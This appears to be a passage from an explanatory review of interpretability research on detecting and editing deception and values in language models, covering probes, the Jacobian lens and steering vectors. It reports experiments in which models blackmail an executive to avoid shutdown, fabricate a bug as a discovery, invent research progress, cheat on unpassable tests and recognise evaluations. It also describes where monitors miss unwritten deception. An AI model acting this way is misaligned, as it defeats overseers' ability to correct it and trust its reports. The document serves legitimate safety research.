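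Role-play also makes it hard to label examples of deception. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent at a facility that has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it wrote the scene like a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, although an actor who speaks false lines is not lying to the audience. When asked who was most likely to write such prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. Apollo's trading scenario is ambiguous in the same way, and a probe trained on such examples might learn to detect acting rather than deception.

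A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. But after the MASK prompts, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. So when Gemini says it is Qwen, it may be mistaken rather than lying.

Researchers could instead label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These labels are usually reliable, but they cover only deception that the model writes down. A probe trained on them might learn to recognise the wording and then miss unwritten deception, which is what researchers need a probe to detect.

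Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that probes trained on simple examples might also detect strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether they do. A developer would need that evidence before pausing a deployment because a probe raised an alarm. Real incidents, such as the attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions that led Anthropic to change its priorities, may provide better examples, but investigators still have to work out what the model was trying to do in each case.

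### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda does not think better labels would make interpretability reliable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who see interpretability as the way to get reliable safeguards overlook its problems, which are as serious as those of relying on behaviour. He used to accept their argument, which is that a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. He agrees with them that behaviour alone is weak evidence.

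Interpretability methods make errors, and Nanda points out that researchers have no ground truth to check them against. It is also very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, because a team that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out.

Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without a breakthrough, he does not expect interpretability or behavioural tests to be that reliable for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He is not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

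He recommends combining imperfect methods that fail for different reasons. Two detectors that each miss 10% of deceptions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases. A mediocre probe can therefore be valuable alongside a better monitor that reads the model's output.

Most of these problems would remain even if the linear representation hypothesis were wholly true. Linear probes could then read nearly every feature, except those packed too tightly for a weighted sum to separate. The French example could not occur, and a search for directions would not miss a concept because of its form. But researchers would still not know which of their examples were deceptive, and they could still mistake a perfect detector of role-play for a detector of deception. False alarms would still outnumber correct detections when deception is rare. A model might also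 mislead people without having any feature for deception. Better labels would therefore help this plan more than a proof of the strong version would.

### Reading what a model does not write

In 2025, Nanda thought that reading models' written reasoning was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. Models' written reasoning has since become less informative, which makes even an imperfect view of their activations more useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

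Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is a current method that relies on linearity. It shows which words a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. The researchers measured how small changes to the activations at one layer alter the activations at the final layer. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian, and averaging it over 1,000 prompts gives a single matrix *J* for each layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the lens computes

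scores = *WJh*

where *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. Each row of *WJ* is a direction for one word, so the lens works like a set of linear probes, one for every word in the vocabulary, that need no labelled examples.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words suggesting that the scenario was a test. The model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This shows the model was using the information in those directions.

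The lens also picked up signs of deception in less artificial settings. After failing to find a bug it had been asked to look for, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote "add", before its text contained any hint of deception. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks answered 40 ordinary coding requests. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its replies, but almost never at the start of a comparison model's.

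Averaging works only if a direction has a similar effect in different contexts. Suppose the model with the English and French axis detects deception by squaring the number. Increasing the number strengthens the deception signal in English and weakens it in French, so the effects cancel in the average and the lens misses the signal. The improved J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, fits separate matrices to different groups of activations. But it then combines them into one matrix per layer, so it could miss the same signal.

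It is less clear how well the lens works on other models. It found the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this, while the older logit lens, which leaves out *J*, found neither. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better on GPT-2, a much older model, at all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium version.

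A reading with no suspicious words is weak evidence that a model is honest. The basic lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, and Anthropic does not claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the representations it can read. Habitual behaviour, in particular, may not pass through them.

Suspicious words are also ambiguous, because the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 invented a bug, when Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test, and when Opus 4.5 recognised that an auditor had given it fabricated search results. The word referred to the model's own fabrication only in the first case. In the last, it referred to the auditor's, although Opus 4.5 then ignored the results and reported research progress it had invented. An alarm triggered by "fake" would also flag a model for noticing someone else's fabrication, and training a probe to tell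 the cases apart would again require labelled examples.

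## Editing a model's traits and values through directions

A probe only reads a model's activations. But if a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has its own direction, developers could also change it by adding or subtracting a vector. In a 2023 blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made the optimistic case that once researchers know a trait's direction, they can strengthen the trait, remove it or blend it with others without fully understanding how the network works.

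Millidge called his evidence for the linear representation hypothesis circumstantial. Some image generators have directions for sunglasses and long hair, and moving along them changes those features in the picture. Users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, also merge models by averaging their weights, and the merged models work. Merging involves weights rather than activations, so it supports the hypothesis only indirectly. When commenters raised counterexamples, Millidge guessed that networks are "probably '90% linear'" in their features, but called the number completely uncalibrated.

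For editing, 90% could be enough if it includes the traits that matter. Millidge also wrote that he might be wrong, because people may notice only the linear features, or because training a model against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into non-linear ones.

### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with pairs of examples that differ in the trait. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions. For each question they recorded the activation *a*₊ at an answer that shows the trait and the activation *a*₋ at one that does not. The steering vector is the average difference:

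*v* = average of (*a*₊ − *a*₋)

Averaging should cancel whatever else differs between the examples. While the model runs, the researchers add *λv* to the activation *h* at one layer. *λ* sets the strength, and a negative *λ* suppresses the trait.

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied this technique to character traits in Anthropic's work on persona vectors. Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the version that *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) re-implements, the model responds under five pairs of prompts, and in each pair one prompt elicits the trait and the other suppresses it.

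Developers can subtract a persona vector from a model's activations while it runs. They can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during training, which is called preventative steering. Suppose a training set contains flattering answers, and fitting them would move the activations 3 units along the sycophancy direction. If developers add those 3 units themselves, the model already fits the data, so training does little to build sycophancy into the weights. They remove the vector after training.

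*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making things up) raised the trait from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy ended at 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models, and hallucination at 70% to 95%. The vector therefore replaced only part of the change that training would otherwise have made.

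The hallucination vector had a larger unintended effect. On HarmBench, a test of whether models give in to harmful requests, the success rate of attacks fell from 61% to 22% in the Llama model, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% in the two Qwen models. Much of this drop may come from restoring refusals that training on hallucinations had weakened. The sycophancy vector raised the Llama model's rate from 8% to 12%, although each figure comes from a single run. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the side effects.

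### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such directions affect behaviour in a large commercial model. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "calm" to "desperate". To find each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns found in neutral text. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

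The researchers first checked what the vectors respond to. In one test, a user reports taking some amount of a painkiller, and the readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, with the wording otherwise unchanged. But *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that much of the evidence from reading emotions in text is weak. Simple averages of word vectors could also identify the emotion in a text, even after all texts that named it were removed. For example, stories about despair use words such as "arrest" and "jobless", which are enough to identify the emotion.

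That objection does not apply to the steering experiments. Sofroniew and colleagues used a blackmail scenario much like the one in the Jacobian lens test. They added or subtracted emotion vectors one-twentieth as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

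They also gave Claude seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% under strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% under strong steering towards it. In the example they describe, nothing in Claude's text sounded desperate, so a monitor that read only the text would have found no sign of the cause.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that steering identifies a "control handle", which the model may not use when it isn't being steered. Sofroniew and colleagues partly addressed this concern by asking Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and measuring how closely its preferences tracked each emotion vector's activation without steering. Across 35 emotions, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with how much steering with the vector changed the preferences, as one would expect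 if Claude normally uses these directions.

Steadily increasing a feature in the activations can make its effect on behaviour rise and then fall. Adding a little of the anger vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage.

### Many concepts steer poorly

Emotions may be an unusually favourable case. Tan and colleagues earlier tested steering in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets, mostly about personality, opinions or attitudes to AI risk. For each question, they measured how increasing *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5 changed the score of the answer that expressed the trait relative to the other answer.

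Steering worked fairly well for some traits, including corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) in one dataset. For several others, it moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. An average can hide this, since a vector that helps on 60% of inputs and has the opposite effect on 40% still looks mildly useful.

Part of the problem was that the vectors also encoded the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether A or B was the answer that showed the trait, but many vectors still worked much better when it was one particular letter. They also found that steering transfers less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaves differently. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to give a model a value it lacks, because the vector has to work where the model's usual behaviour is furthest from the target.

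Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for why steering failed on some traits. The datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, or the model may represent what people call one trait as several separate things. The model may also not represent the trait linearly, which is the only one of these explanations that counts against the linear representation hypothesis.

Successful steering is also limited evidence for the hypothesis, as they point out. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough step, so a small push can work on familiar prompts even if the representation is curved. A vector that keeps working on very different prompts is better evidence. In their tests, traits that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on altered ones, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

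### Readable but not steerable

A concept can be perfectly linear and easy to read, and still be useless for steering. Suppose a model writes a feature along the direction *w*, but the weights *M* that process the activation next ignore that direction, so that *Mw* = 0. Then

*M*(*h* + *λw*) = *Mh* + *λMw* = *Mh*

and adding the vector changes nothing, however large *λ* is. A probe can still read the feature, because a probe looks at the activation directly.

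Something like this happens in real models. In May 2026 Anthropic described two features that both responded to the word "green" and both raised the probability of green-related words. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from "green" to "red", but suppressing the second did not affect that answer. The second feature fed into later features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

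They then tested whether these later connections predict which features will steer the model. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in ten groups of similar-looking features, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. Its score improved modestly, from 0.446 with the usual descriptions alone to 0.355 when it also saw the connections. In a blackmail test on Claude Haiku 4.5, only one of several "desperation" features made the model blackmail anyone. Judging by the connections, that feature seemed to be related to acting on desperation, and the others to talking about it.

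Probes can pick up directions that the model hardly uses. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions that most influence later layers, typical detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved substantially. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) also found that steering multimodal models usually works best at a layer before the one where a concept is easiest to read. By that layer, the model has less room to change its answer.

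### Moving a day around the circle

Steering can fail for another reason even when the model uses the feature. For example, in an idealised version of the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78).

A researcher who wants to move every day forward by one might add this vector to all of them. Friday is at about (−0.90, −0.43), and adding the vector gives (−1.28, 0.35). The nearest day to that point is Thursday, so the vector has moved Friday back one day.

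| Starting day | After adding the vector | After rotating by one-seventh of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | Monday | Monday |

The vector moves three of the seven days forward, leaves two where they are and moves two backwards. The standard method, which averages the seven differences between one day and the next, does even worse, because those differences add up to zero and the resulting steering vector has length zero.

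*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, in real data, steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. In the circle of days, these differences point in seven directions, but the days can still be linear in Olah's sense. The edit fails only because it adds a fixed vector. Rotation works, and it is a linear operation because it multiplies the activation by a matrix.

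The same problem can arise with values, because the right change often depends on the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "loving" made Claude more sycophantic and steering away from it made Claude harsher. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, steering towards "loving" led Claude to encourage the delusion. A developer may want more warmth towards a grieving user and more resistance to a deluded one, but no single push along this direction provides both. Developers could use a probe to decide when to steer and in which direction, but they would then have to write the rule for when warmth is appropriate, which is much of the value they hoped to edit.

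### Whether a value is a direction

A model can represent an emotion concept at one moment, while a value is closer to a disposition to act in certain ways across many situations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) draws this distinction using Aristotle's idea of character, and notes that the evidence from Claude concerns emotion concepts.

A model that follows the rule "keep secrets unless someone is in danger" could represent "secret" and "danger" as directions, while the rule itself lies in the weights that connect them to its answers. Adding the "danger" vector would make the model reveal secrets too readily, and subtracting it would make the model keep secrets it should reveal. Extending the exception to financial fraud, for example, would require changing the connections, which neither edit does.

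Sofroniew and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and they found no lasting mood. They also compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant. Assuming the vectors kept their meaning, training made the "brooding" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "playful" and "spiteful" vectors less active. The researchers attribute such shifts mainly to changes in how circuits connect concepts. If they are right, training changed Claude's temperament mostly by changing when it uses concepts it already had.

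What steering can achieve depends on how the model represents a trait. If many circuits use one direction for honesty, a single vector could make the model more honest even in situations nobody tested. If honesty is instead a collection of separate habits, a vector may change some of them but not others, and success in one setting would be weak evidence of success in another. A tendency that resembles the tacit knowledge Smith describes may have no direction. Steering might still help by changing something the behaviour depends on, as when adding "calm" stopped the blackmail without anyone finding a direction for blackmail.

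### Changing values by further training

Developers can train a model's values without knowing how the model represents them. They supply examples or rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts whichever weights affect the result, including those behind non-linear features and behaviors that are spread across the model.

Training can work well on problems that developers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, and the improvement carried over to a new benchmark, long test conversations and larger models. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip.

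Training may change a model's behaviour only in situations like the training examples. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas transferred better and cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The researchers had to find examples that taught the right lesson, but they did not need to know whether the model represented its values as directions.

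Developers can also build a steering vector into the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that these weight changes survived later training, but the old behaviour still returned in some runs. Later training may have restored the behaviour in another way, which would be easy if the trait depended on more than one direction.

Steering has a clearer advantage when the edit only has to be temporary. Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests. This could have meant that training had worked or that the model recognised the tests. According to Google DeepMind, during an audit before the model's release, Anthropic steered it against recognising tests. The vector only had to make it harder for Claude to tell that it was in a test, not give Claude better values.
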